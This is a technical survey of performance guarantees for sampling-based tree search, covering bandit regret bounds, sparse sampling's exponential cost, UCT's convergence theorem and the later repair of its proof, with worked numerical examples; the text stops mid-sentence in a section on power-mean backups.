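# Performance guarantees for sampling-based tree search under limited computation

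## Planning by simulation and what a guarantee can promise

Sampling-based tree search is a family of methods for choosing an action by simulating what might follow from it. A program tries out sequences of actions in a simulator, starting from its present situation, arranges the results as a tree of possible futures, and takes the action whose branch looks best. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi, works this way. *Simulation-based Search* (Silver and Barreto, 2022) also mentions process control, robotics and logistics as fields that use lookahead planning.

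The search always runs out of time before it has examined every possible future, so it chooses an action based on a partial sample. Computer scientists and statisticians have proved many bounds on how much worse that action can be than the best one after a given amount of computation. They have also found problems where closing that gap would take more computation than any computer could perform.

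### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and random transitions. Taking action a in state s yields a reward and leads to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on s and a, not on anything that happened earlier. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

For a large problem, nobody can write down all the transition probabilities. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) instead assumes that the planner has a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a reward and one randomly drawn next state. Each query to the simulator is a call. A generative model gives less information than a full table of probabilities but more than ordinary experience, since the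 planner can return to any state and query it again. Separate calls give independent answers, and *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* (Jamieson) includes this property in the definition.

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected total discounted reward from acting optimally from s onwards. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Q(s, a) therefore equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and V(s) is the largest of the action values at s.

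A small tree shows the calculation. Let γ be 0.9 and let two decisions remain. At the root, action A pays 1 and leads to state X, while action B pays nothing and leads to state Y or state Z with equal probability. Each of these states offers two final actions, which pay 2 and 0 in X, 6 and 1 in Y, and 2 and 1 in Z. The planner begins at the leaves and keeps the better action in each state, which gives V(X) = 2, V(Y) = 6 and V(Z) = 2. It then carries these values up to the root:

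Q(root, A) = 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

Q(root, B) = 0 + 0.9 × (½ × 6 + ½ × 2) = 3.6

B is the better action, although A gives a larger immediate reward. If the planner has only a generative model and calls it once for B, the model returns Z half the time. The planner then estimates B's value at 1.8 and wrongly picks A, at a loss of 0.8. With ten calls for B, it errs only if Y turns up at most twice, which has a probability of about 5.5 percent.

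Real problems rarely end after two steps, but discounting limits how deep the planner must look. Kearns and colleagues give this limit, the effective horizon, as log_γ(ε(1 − γ)/Rmax), where Rmax bounds the size of any single reward. All rewards beyond this depth together add at most ε. With Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, the effective horizon is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 688 steps for γ = 0.99. Even 44 steps is far too deep for an exhaustive search. With two actions per state and no randomness, the tree already has 2⁴⁴ leaves, about 17.6 trillion, and every random transition adds branches.

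An exact planner would back values up through that whole tree. Theorists like to reason about such a planner because optimal actions have clean properties, but nobody runs one on a large problem. Guarantees are still possible for a planner that stops early, partly because a sample of the tree can stand in for the whole, as Kearns and colleagues showed with their sparse sampling algorithm. What else can be proved depends largely on how the planner allocates its calls.

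### Bandits and the UCB1 rule

The multi-armed bandit is a classic simplified model of choosing what to simulate next. A player faces K slot machines, or arms, each with an unknown average payoff, and chooses one to pull in each round. The player can use what they already know by pulling the arm that has done best so far, or pull another to learn more about whether it is better. The player's regret is the expected total reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time.

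Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple rule for this problem called UCB1, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the rule gives each arm the index

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / s)

where t is the number of pulls made in total and s the number made on that arm, and it pulls the arm with the highest index. Suppose that after 100 pulls one arm has averaged 0.7 over 90 of them and another has averaged 0.5 over 10. The indices are about 1.02 and 1.46, so the rule pulls the second arm, whose true average is still very uncertain.

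The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For s independent payoffs between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds the true mean by c or more is at most exp(−2sc²), and the same bound holds for falling short by c or more. Setting c to √(2 ln t / s) makes this bound exp(−4 ln t), or t⁻⁴. The index therefore falls below the arm's true mean with probability at most t⁻⁴.

The regret bound follows in a few steps. UCB1 pulls an arm whose mean is Δ below the best arm's only if the best arm's average has fallen unusually low, the worse arm's average has risen unusually high, or the worse arm's bonus is still larger than half of Δ. The first two events are rare enough that their probabilities sum to a small constant over all time. Over n rounds, the third cannot occur once the worse arm has been pulled 8 ln n / Δ² times. The expected number of pulls of that arm is thus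 at most 8 ln n / Δ² plus a constant. Each pull adds Δ to the expected regret, so the regret is at most 8 ln n / Δ plus a constant, summed over the worse arms. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no rule that does well on every problem can keep regret from growing at least logarithmically, so UCB1 can be improved only in its constants.

For two arms with a gap of 0.2, the bound after a million pulls is about 553, far less than the 100,000 that pulling at random would lose. After a thousand pulls the bound is about 277, which is still true but uninformative, because pulling the wrong arm every time would lose only 200.

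The proof by Auer and colleagues holds if an arm's expected next payoff, given its earlier ones, always equals the same mean, even if the payoffs are not fully independent. This condition fails inside a search tree.

### One simulation, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree a little at a time, repeating a loop until its budget runs out (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012, *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*). Each pass through the loop is one simulation and has four steps.

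1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program follows a rule such as UCB1 from node to node until it reaches the edge of the tree built so far.
2. Expansion. It adds a new node there.
3. Evaluation. It estimates how good the new node is. The older method is a rollout, in which the program plays on with random or simple moves to the end and records the result. AlphaZero skips the rollout and takes the estimate from a neural network.
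4. Backup. It passes the result back along the path to the root, and every node on the way raises its visit count by one and updates its average.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the root action with the best average or, in some versions, the one with the most visits. The tree grows unevenly, deep where results have been good and shallow elsewhere. The method is "anytime", meaning the program can stop after any simulation and still return an action.

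The exact calculation in the small tree above used the value of the better action in each state, whereas the backup step here stores an average over whatever the search has tried below a node. After one visit to each of the two actions in Y, the average is 3.5, while the true value of Y is 6. As selection comes to favour the better action, the average climbs towards 6, and the payoffs returned to the root from B climb with it. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) proposed running UCB1 at every node despite this drift, under the name UCT, and gave a convergence theorem meant to handle it. Kocsis and Szepesvári wanted a planner to have a small chance of error if stopped early and to converge to the best action if left running. A planner can meet the second requirement while failing the first badly.

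### Kinds of guarantee

Convergence in the limit is the weaker of the two guarantees. A planner is consistent if its recommended action becomes optimal as the budget grows without limit. Silver and Barreto call a planning procedure "sound" when it converges this way, and they require simulation-based search to keep trying every action forever. Consistency doesn't limit how many simulations a planner may need, so a program that recommended actions at random for its first 10¹⁰⁰ simulations and searched sensibly after that would be consistent.

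A finite-budget bound gives an upper limit on the expected loss for each budget n. Some bounds count n in calls and others in simulations, and the two are not directly comparable because one simulation may use dozens of calls. For a fixed-accuracy bound, the user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the theorem gives a number of calls after which the action is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. This is called a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 independent samples are enough to estimate a single average payoff between 0 and 1 to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, and 18,445 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01.

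Bounds also differ in what they assume about the problem. The UCB1 bound is problem-dependent: it depends on the gap Δ and grows without limit as Δ shrinks towards zero. A worst-case bound must hold for every gap. For K arms, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give the best achievable worst-case regret as order √(nK), far above ln n. The two rates are consistent because the logarithmic bound eventually becomes the smaller one on any fixed problem, but for any fixed n there are problems with gaps of about 1/√n on which the player is still close to guessing. A user who does not know the gaps can rely only on the worst-case bound.

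Most of these are bounds on an average, which can be small even when some runs go badly. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that UCB's regret over n rounds usually stays near its small expected value, but that it is proportional to n, as if the player had learned almost nothing, with a probability that falls only as a power of n. Rules designed for a number of rounds fixed in advance can make such runs exponentially rare, but anytime rules, which work without that information, in general cannot.

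### Cumulative and simple regret

The regret in the UCB1 theorem is cumulative, meaning that it sums the losses from every pull. What matters for a planner is simple regret, the value lost by the action it finally recommends, because a bad action in simulation wastes only computing time. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial on seriously ill patients, every wrong treatment does harm, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics firm comparing face creams before launch cares only about the cream it ends up selling.

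The two aims require different sampling. Suppose two actions succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. A planner divides 1,000 simulations between them, then recommends the action with the higher observed success rate.

| Simulations (better / worse action) | Cumulative regret | Chance of recommending the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 980 / 20 | 2 | about 19% |
| 500 / 500 | 50 | under 0.1% |

The lopsided split is 25 times cheaper as play and far worse as research, since twenty trials say very little about the second action.

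Bubeck and colleagues proved this as a theorem. If a rule keeps its cumulative regret below a constant times some function f(n) on every problem, then its expected simple regret cannot in general fall faster than exp(−D f(n)), where the constant D depends on the problem. The theorem covers problems with three or more arms that pay 0 or 1, and the bound holds for at least one ordering of the arms. This happens because the best arm may start with a run of zeros and look bad. A rule with low cumulative regret pulls bad-looking arms only about ln n times, which is too few to make this mistake exponentially unlikely. With UCB, f(n) is ln n, so simple regret can shrink only as a power of n, whereas pulling every arm equally often makes it shrink exponentially.

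The theorem favours equal sampling only when n is large. With many arms and a moderate budget, equal sampling gives each arm few samples, while UCB soon concentrates on the few arms worth comparing. In simulations with 20 arms, Bubeck and colleagues found UCB ahead at moderate budgets. They never saw equal sampling overtake it, because by the time it would have done so the simple regret was too small for the computer to represent. The worst-case bounds for the two methods are nearly the same, both close to √(K/n). *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022), a later paper that treats tree search of depth one as a problem of this kind, still describes simple regret as the least understood measure in the field, which is a reason not to read too much into either result.

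Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, argue more broadly that tree search is not a bandit problem. Bandit rules avoid actions that currently look poor, even when simulating one of them again would be most useful, and they don't specify when to stop. If each simulation has a cost c, measured in the same units as reward, a planner can also decide when to stop. Hay and colleagues prove that the best such planner runs, on average, no more simulations than the value of perfect information divided by c. They also bound the actual number in one simple case, a choice between an action of known value and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best planner then never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 when c is a thousandth of the reward for a success. A planner that looks only one simulation ahead tends to stop too soon,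 because a single result is often not enough to change which action it would choose.

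## Sparse sampling: a guarantee that ignores the number of states

Classical planning methods compute a value for every state, so their running time grows with the number of states. They cannot be used when there are too many states to list, or infinitely many, as when a state includes a robot's exact position and speed. Kearns and colleagues, who first presented sparse sampling in 1999, proved that a planner with a generative model can choose near-optimal actions using a number of calls to the model that does not depend on the number of states. However, the number of calls grows exponentially with the effective horizon.

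### The algorithm

The planner has two settings, a width C and a depth H. From the current state, it calls the generative model C times for each of the k actions. From each next state it receives, it again makes C calls per action, and it continues in this way until the tree is H steps deep. It then works backwards. The leaves get the value 0. The estimated value of an action is its reward plus γ times the average value of its C sampled next states:

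Q̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (1/C) × (V̂(s₁) + … + V̂(s_C))

The estimated value of a state, V̂(s), is the largest of its k action values. At the root, the planner takes the action with the highest estimate. After acting, it discards the tree and builds a new one from the next state.

This is the exact backward calculation with a sample average in place of each expected value. Every branch gets the same number of calls, however bad it looks. With two actions, C = 3 and H = 4, building the tree takes 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,554 calls.

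The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of states because the planner only has to estimate the average value of the next state, not the transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to one of a billion states, all equally likely, whose values lie between 0 and 10. A thousand samples reach at most a millionth of those states, far too few to estimate the transition probabilities well. But by Hoeffding's inequality, they give the average value of the next state to within 0.43 with 95 percent confidence, and the same would be true with a trillion states.

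### The theorem

For a tolerance ε and rewards no larger than Rmax in size, Kearns and colleagues set

Vmax = Rmax / (1 − γ)

λ = ε(1 − γ)² / 4

H = log_γ(λ / Vmax), rounded up

C = (Vmax² / λ²) × (2H ln(kH Vmax² / λ²) + ln(Rmax / λ))

Here Vmax is the largest value any state can have, and λ is the sampling error that the proof allows at each node. Their Theorem 1 shows that the running time per decision is O((kC)^H) and that the policy of running the planner afresh in every state has a value within ε of the optimum from every starting state. Neither bound depends on the number of states. The policy's value is an expectation over both the planner's random samples and the environment's randomness, so a particular run can lose more than ε.

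### Why it holds

The proof begins with a single node and assumes, for now, that the exact value of each sampled next state is available. The only error then comes from averaging over C samples instead of taking the expectation over all next states. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, a Chernoff bound such as Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of this average being off by more than λ is at most exp(−λ²C / Vmax²).

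In fact the planner has only estimates of those values, each made from a smaller tree. Let α_n be the largest error in an action value estimated from a tree n steps deep. At depth 0 the estimate is simply 0, so α₀ = Vmax. Each further level adds a sampling error of at most λ, and discounting then shrinks the total:

α_{n+1} = γ(λ + α_n)

Taking the maximum over actions adds no error, because if every action value is off by at most α, their maximum is too. Unrolling the recursion gives α_H = λ(γ + γ² + … + γ^H) + γ^H Vmax. The choice of H makes the last term at most λ, so the whole sum is at most λ/(1 − γ), a bound that does not grow with the depth of the tree.

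This holds only if no node in the tree has an unlucky sample. The tree contains at most about (kC)^H estimates, so the probability that any of them fails is at most (kC)^H × exp(−λ²C / Vmax²). As C grows, the exponential shrinks faster than the first factor grows, and the theorem's C is large enough to bring the product below δ = λ/Rmax. RL Theory's *online planning*, a lecture on the same algorithm, points out a problem with this step. The states in the tree are random, and adding up failure probabilities is not valid for events picked at random after the fact. The lecture's proof instead goes through the states in the order the planner reaches them. The samples drawn at a newly reached state are independent of how the planner got there, which makes the sum valid.

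A bound on the expected loss from one decision also gives a bound for the whole policy. At the root, the estimates of two actions may err in opposite directions, so the chosen action can be worse than the best by up to 2λ/(1 − γ). With probability at most δ, the estimates miss their error bound and the choice may be arbitrarily bad, which adds at most 2δVmax to the expected loss. The expected loss from one decision is therefore at most β = 2λ/(1 − γ) + 2δVmax. By a lemma that holds for any policy, if the expected loss of the policy's action is at most β in every state, the policy's value is at most β/(1 − γ) below the optimum.

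The lemma follows from adding up the loss at each step. A policy that follows the planner for one step and then acts optimally loses at most β compared with the optimal policy. Following the planner for a second step adds at most γβ to the loss, a third adds at most γ²β, and the series sums to β/(1 − γ). This bound is tight. If a single state has two actions that both lead back to it, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 1 − β, a planner that always picks the second loses exactly β/(1 − γ). For sparse sampling, β is 4λ/(1 − γ), so the total loss is 4λ/(1 − γ)², which equals ε by the choice of λ.

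The argument requires new samples at every decision. RL Theory warns against reusing old samples to save computation, because an unlucky sample would then cause the same mistake on every visit to a state. With new samples, the mistake is rare on each visit.

### A worked budget

Take two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a maximum reward of 1. Then Vmax is 10 and λ is 0.00025. The depth is log_0.9(0.000025) = 100.6, which rounds up to 101. The ratio Vmax²/λ² is 1.6 billion and the bracket in the formula for C is about 5,362, so C is about 8.6 × 10¹². The bound is

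(2 × 8.6 × 10¹²)¹⁰¹ ≈ 10¹³³⁷ calls

for a single decision. No computer will ever make that many calls, and a planner that makes far fewer has no guarantee from this theorem. By comparison, RL Theory gives the cost of sampling every state and action and then solving the resulting table as about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) calls, up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Here that is about 200,000 calls per state. Going by the two bounds alone, the table is cheaper for any problem with fewer than 10¹³⁰⁰ states. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions.

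Some of this number comes from looseness in the proof, and some is needed for the theorem's guarantee. Changing one element of the proof or the guarantee at a time shows roughly how much each contributes.

| Version | Depth H | Width C | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem as stated | 101 | 8.6 × 10¹² | 10¹³³⁷ |
| C large enough for one reliable estimate, not all at once | 101 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰⁵³ |
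| Fewer samples at deeper levels | 101 | 8.6 × 10¹² at the root | 10⁸⁷⁵ |
| One decision within 0.1 of the best, with 95% probability | 73 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁷ |
| Leaf values known to within 0.1 | 57 | 4.7 × 10¹² | 10⁷⁴⁰ |

The second row leaves out the requirement that every estimate in the tree be good at the same time. That requirement multiplies C by about 650, and the tree raises this factor to the 101st power. The increase is mostly looseness in the bound, since a few bad estimates deep in the tree would hardly change the averages above them. However, the second row is only an illustration, because the guarantee has not been proved without the requirement.

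Using the same width at every depth is also wasteful. An error at depth i is multiplied by γ^i by the time it reaches the root, so deeper estimates can be less accurate. Kearns and colleagues suggest taking γ^(2i)C samples at depth i, which they say increases the error only a little and reduces the running time to its square root. The running time falls by less than that here, because neither the number of actions nor the logarithmic part of C shrinks in proportion.

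The fourth row is for making one good decision instead of finding a good policy. It differs from the first row because the lemma sets a stricter requirement for a policy, not because the analysis is loose. The expected loss must be at most 0.01 per decision so that the losses add up to no more than 0.1. In the last row, the planner starts from approximate values at the leaves instead of zeros, a variant that Kearns and colleagues say has a similar guarantee. AlphaZero's value network also supplies approximate leaf values, though nobody can guarantee a bound on its error in every state.

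None of these changes brings the required computation close to what a computer can do, because most of it comes from the algorithm's design. Sparse sampling builds a separate subtree under every sampled state, so the number of states multiplies at each level. In a problem with only one action, averaging the total rewards from roughly 18,000 simulated futures of a hundred steps each is enough to estimate the root's value to within about 0.1, but sparse sampling would still build a tree with C^H leaves. The tree is needed only when the planner must choose between actions, because finding the best action in a state requires estimating the value of each action there.

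Sparse sampling requires fewer calls in easier settings, but still too many to be practical. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) reports that it requires at least 8 billion calls on a small test problem with five actions and a tolerance of 1.

Merging repeated states is a more useful way to reduce computation. If two nodes at the same depth represent the same state, the planner can keep one and drop the other's subtree. If only N₀ states are reachable, the tree then has at most N₀ nodes at each depth. When every action is deterministic, its C samples are identical, so the tree has only k^H leaves.

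### One rewarded leaf

Kearns and colleagues used a deterministic problem to prove that no planner can entirely avoid the exponential computation. The states form a binary tree of depth H, and the two actions lead to the left and right child. One leaf, chosen at random, has reward Rmax, and every other state has reward zero.

The planner starts at the root and must find out which side of the tree holds the prize. A call at an interior node returns a reward of zero and a child, which gives no information about where the prize is. A call at a leaf shows only whether that leaf holds the prize. After q calls, the planner has therefore found the prize with probability at most q/2^H. It could instead rule out one side by checking every leaf there, but that takes 2^(H−1) calls. Until it has checked a large share of the leaves, its choice of side is hardly better than a coin toss, so it needs on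 the order of 2^H calls.

The tree can be as deep as the prize stays worth finding. Kearns and colleagues take Rmax = 1 and H = log_γ ε, the depth at which a reward of 1 is worth ε at the root. This gives

2^H = (1/ε)^(ln 2 / ln(1/γ))

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, H is about 21.9 and the bound is about 4 million calls. The argument needs a slightly shallower tree, because at exactly this depth a planner that never finds the prize loses only ε, which the tolerance permits. At depth 20, the prize is worth 0.12, which exceeds ε, and there are still about a million leaves. This change affects the constant but not the exponential growth.

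Four million calls is a modest number, but it rises steeply with the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 and the same tolerance, the formula gives about 10⁶⁹ calls. No planner that relies only on a generative model can do much better on every problem, however it chooses its samples. The bound does not apply to a planner that has further information, such as a hint about where the prize is, or to one that needs to succeed only on some problems.

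### The gap between the bounds

In the worked case, the lower bound is 4 million and the upper bound is 10¹³³⁷. With γ fixed, the lower bound grows polynomially in 1/ε, with an exponent of about 6.6 at γ = 0.9. The upper bound grows faster, as (1/ε)^O(log 1/ε), because its exponent rises as the tolerance ε shrinks. Halving ε to 0.05 multiplies the lower bound by about 96 and the upper bound by about 10¹⁶³.

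Both bounds come from trees whose depth is proportional to log(1/ε), but each state has two children in the lower bound and kC children in sparse sampling. C is at least of order 1/ε², because an average needs that many samples to be accurate to within ε. Multiplying 1/ε² by itself log(1/ε) times gives the upper bound. The hidden-leaf problem does not show that a planner must branch this widely, and Kearns and colleagues left open whether some algorithm could succeed with a polynomial number of calls.

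A polynomial guarantee was already known for problems where an action can lead to only a limited number of next states, N. In *Blazing the trails before beating the path*, first presented in 2016, Grill, Valko and Munos (2026) credit earlier work with a bound of about (1/ε)^(2 + log(kN)/log(1/γ)) for uniform sampling. The exponent grows with N, so the bound gives no guarantee when the number of possible next states is unlimited, which is the case sparse sampling was designed for. Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2026) still knew of no algorithm with a polynomial guarantee for every problem when they first presented *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* in 2019. Their own algorithm needs about 1/ε⁴ calls, but for a changed objective that also rewards the planner for acting randomly.

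*Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations* (Beck, Jentzen and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that estimates the action values with runtime polynomial in 1/ε, for a fixed discount factor and a finite set of actions. This holds for any number of states and possible successors.

Their method is called multilevel Monte Carlo. Let Q_l be the action values for a planner that looks l steps ahead. The values for n steps can be written as a first rough value plus a series of corrections:

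Q_n = Q₁ + (Q₂ − Q₁) + (Q₃ − Q₂) + … + (Q_n − Q_{n−1})

The later corrections are small because an extra step of lookahead matters less the further away it is, and a small quantity needs fewer samples to reach the same absolute accuracy. The planner therefore uses many samples for the shallow terms, which take little computation, and only a few for the deep ones, which take much more. It evaluates both halves of each correction at the same sampled next state, so much of the randomness cancels. Sparse sampling instead computes the deepest available estimate at each of its C samples.

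Level l uses M^(n−l) samples, where the constant M depends on γ and the number of actions but not on ε. The total computation is at most proportional to (3M)^n, while the error shrinks like αⁿ for some α below 1. Reaching accuracy ε takes about log(1/ε)/log(1/α) levels, so the computation required is at most a constant times (1/ε)^β, with β = ln(3M)/ln(1/α). *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* (Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang, 2025) compares the two approaches on problems that also reward randomness. It concludes that plain nested averaging cannot achieve polynomial complexity there, which suggests that the faster growth is inherent to sparse sampling rather than a result of loose analysis.

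The new bound is polynomial but far from practical. For two actions and γ = 0.9, the best choice of M is about 80,000 and gives an exponent of about 137, compared with 6.6 in the lower bound. With constants included, the bound for estimating the root's action values to a typical error of 0.1 is around 10³⁰⁰ calls. Beck and colleagues warn that the computation may become impractical when the discount factor is close to 1, because the exponent can then grow without limit. The hidden-leaf bound shows that some such growth is unavoidable. In *Graph Sparse Sampling*, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) still describe exponential dependence on the horizon as the worst case for a black-box simulator, and their planner avoids it only under extra conditions on the problem. Other algorithms keep the same worst case but aim to do better on easy problems by using fewer calls on actions that already look poor.

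## UCT: the algorithm, its theorem and the gap in the proof

UCT is the best-known algorithm of this kind. It runs a separate UCB1 bandit at every node of the tree to choose which action to simulate next, whereas sparse sampling makes the same number of calls on every branch. Kocsis and Szepesvári pointed out that if a planner can ignore half of the actions at every level, a search D levels deep takes only (1/2)^D of the work, about a millionth for D = 20.

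At a node for state s, each action a is an arm. Its payoff in one simulation is the total discounted reward from that node onwards. UCT picks the action with the highest value of

Q̂(s, a) + 2C_p √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q̂(s, a) is the action's average payoff so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has chosen a there, and the constant C_p sets how much the search explores. With C_p = 1/√2, this is exactly the UCB1 index. When the budget runs out, UCT recommends the root action with the highest average payoff.

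The saving depends on simulations returning to the same states. If chance leads to a new state almost every time, no node collects enough results to guide the search, and UCT does no better than uniform sampling.

### Tests on random game trees

Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on artificial two-player games. Each move by the first player adds a random number between 0 and 127 to a running total, each move by the second player subtracts one from the same range, and the sign of the final total decides the winner. The players learn only the result. Some trees had two moves in each position and a depth of 20, and others had eight moves and a depth of 8. For each shape, Kocsis and Szepesvári generated 200 trees, ran each algorithm 200 times on each tree, and recorded how often it chose the wrong move.

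UCT stopped making errors after examining about as many leaves as alpha-beta, the standard exact method for such games. The error rate of uniform sampling levelled off well above zero, because averaging over all replies, good and bad, can favour the wrong move no matter how many samples are taken.

In further tests, with depths D from 4 to 20 and branching factors B from 2 to 8, the number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as B^(D/2), the square root of the number of leaves. B^(D/2) is about 1,000 for B = 2 and D = 20, where the tree has about a million leaves, and about 4,100 for B = 8 and D = 8, where it has about 16.8 million. The actual simulation counts differ from B^(D/2) by a constant factor.

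These games suit the method because every move contributes to the total and even poor play further down gives some evidence about a move's value. Kocsis and Szepesvári also changed the bonus for these tests so that it shrank faster at deeper levels of the tree, which means the algorithm they tested differs slightly from the one in their theorem. UCT also did well on a sailing problem with random winds, a type of problem the theorem does not cover. It needed fewer calls than two other planners to bring its error below 0.1.

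### The theorem and its waiting time

Theorem 6 of Kocsis and Szepesvári covers problems that end after D steps, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the bonus multiplied by D. They claim that after n simulations, the expected average payoff at the root differs from the optimal value by O(log n / n), and the probability of recommending a wrong action there falls to zero at a polynomial rate (as some power of 1/n). For discounted problems, the planner can cut the search off at the effective horizon.

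The power in the second claim can be tiny. A supporting theorem bounds the failure probability by a constant times

n^(−(ρ/2)(Δ/36)²)

where Δ is the gap between the best root action and the next best, and ρ is a positive constant with no stated value. If ρ is 1 and Δ is 0.2, the exponent is about −0.000015. Halving the bound then takes about 10¹⁹⁵⁰⁰ times as many simulations.

The first claim depends on how long payoffs drift. Let δ_s be the difference between the expected average of an action's first s payoffs and the value to which that average finally converges. The argument for UCB1 still works once the bonus is at least twice the size of this drift. Kocsis and Szepesvári write N₀ for the number of pulls after which this is true of every worse action. The expected number of pulls of an action with gap Δ is then at most

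16C_p² ln n / (Δ/2)² + 2N₀ + π²/3

The error in the node's own average is at most the drift of its best action plus a term of order K(C_p² ln n + N₀)/n, where K is the number of actions.

Just above the leaves, payoffs do not drift and N₀ is 1. Further up, the proof is meant to show only that N₀ is finite. On a fixed problem N₀ is a constant, so the O(log n / n) notation omits it. But it matters a great deal for a planner with a limited budget, because the bound is uninformative until n is well above N₀, and on some problems the n required is astronomically large.

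### Where the proof fails

The payoffs from an inner node are not stationary, because they drift upwards as the search favours the better action there more often, as in state Y of the small tree above. They are not independent either. Suppose the payoffs of the two actions in Y are random, with means of 6 and 1. If the better action does badly in its first few trials, the search switches to the other one, and the node above receives a run of low payoffs that all result from those early trials. In a deeper tree, each payoff at the root depends on choices like this at every level.

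The proof of Theorem 6 works upwards from the leaves. At each level, it must show that a node's average payoff stays close to its mean except with exponentially small probability, because the logarithmic bonus one level up relies on this. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the proof does not establish this property. At this step, the longer version of the proof, by Kocsis, Szepesvári and Willemson, applies a lemma for conditionally independent random variables to variables that are not conditionally independent.

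There may be no better argument for this step. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showed in 2009 that UCB's regret concentrates only polynomially, even in an ordinary bandit with independent payoffs. This means that the probability of a very bad run falls only as a power of the number of rounds. A node just above the leaves is such a bandit, and the logarithmic bonus at its parent is too small to account for the node's rare bad runs.

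The gap affects the claimed rates more than the claim that UCT eventually finds the best action. Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, argues that UCT is still consistent. The bonus of an action keeps growing while the action is not chosen, so the search tries every action in every reachable state infinitely often, and the values should converge level by level. Chang presents this argument informally and says that nobody has stated it formally.

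### A larger bonus

Shah and colleagues repaired the analysis by assuming only polynomial concentration and enlarging the bonus to match. In the case that gives their best rate, the sum of an action's first s payoffs must satisfy

P(sum − sμ ≥ z√s) ≤ β / z^ξ

for every z of at least 1, and likewise for falling short, where μ is the action's limiting value and β and ξ are constants. A bonus of size b covers an error of sb in the sum, which corresponds to z = b√s. To make the probability of a larger error at most t^(−α), the bonus must be

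b = β^(1/ξ) × t^(α/ξ) / √s

Shah and colleagues set α = ξ/4, so the bonus is a constant times t^(1/4)/s^(1/2). With the logarithmic bonus, z would be only of order √(ln t), and the bound on the failure probability would shrink as a power of ln t, which is too slow for the proof.

They then show that a node using the larger bonus has an average payoff that concentrates polynomially too, with new constants. The induction therefore goes through, and for a tree of fixed depth H it gives

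|E[V̂_n] − V*| ≤ γ^H ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2))

where V̂_n is the average payoff at the root after n simulations and ε₀ is the largest error in the leaf values. Discounting shrinks the leaf error on its way up. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, about 35 percent of it remains, however many simulations the planner runs.

The new rate is slower than the one in Theorem 6 because the search explores more. With a bonus of c × t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), a worse action's bonus falls below half its gap Δ only after about (2c/Δ)²√n pulls. For c = 1, Δ = 0.2 and a million simulations, that is 100,000 pulls, compared with about 2,800 in the corresponding bound for UCB1. The payoffs from these pulls lower the average. The extra exploration may still help the planner choose well, since simple regret can fall quickly only if the worse actions get enough samples. The theorem is about the estimated value of the root and does not directly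 bound the loss from the recommended action.

The theorem assumes deterministic transitions, so each action in a given state leads to the same next state, although rewards may be random. Transitions are deterministic in chess and Go but not in most problems of planning under uncertainty. The proof also requires a unique best action at every node, because its bounds divide by the gap between the best action and the next best. Every simulation must also run to depth H, whereas practical programs usually add one node to the tree at a time.

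Shah and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, also used a polynomial bonus, of the form t^(1/2)/s. They consider it qualitatively similar to their own, but their theorem does not cover it.

### Random transitions and power means

Shah and colleagues treated random transitions in an appendix to the 2022 journal version, by reducing them to the deterministic case. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe this as a high-level argument without an explicit algorithm, and they supply an algorithm and a proof. Their method estimates an action's value as its average reward plus γ times the average of the next states' values, weighted by how often each state has occurred. They prove that this estimate concentrates at the same polynomial rate as the values of the next states. Random transitions therefore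 leave the n^(−1/2) rate unchanged, though not necessarily its constant factor. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) also extends the polynomial concentration analysis to random transitions.

Dam and colleagues also change the backup. A node's average payoff underestimates its value, because it includes simulations of worse actions. Taking the highest action estimate instead tends to overestimate the value, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often one that has been lucky. The power mean lies between the two:

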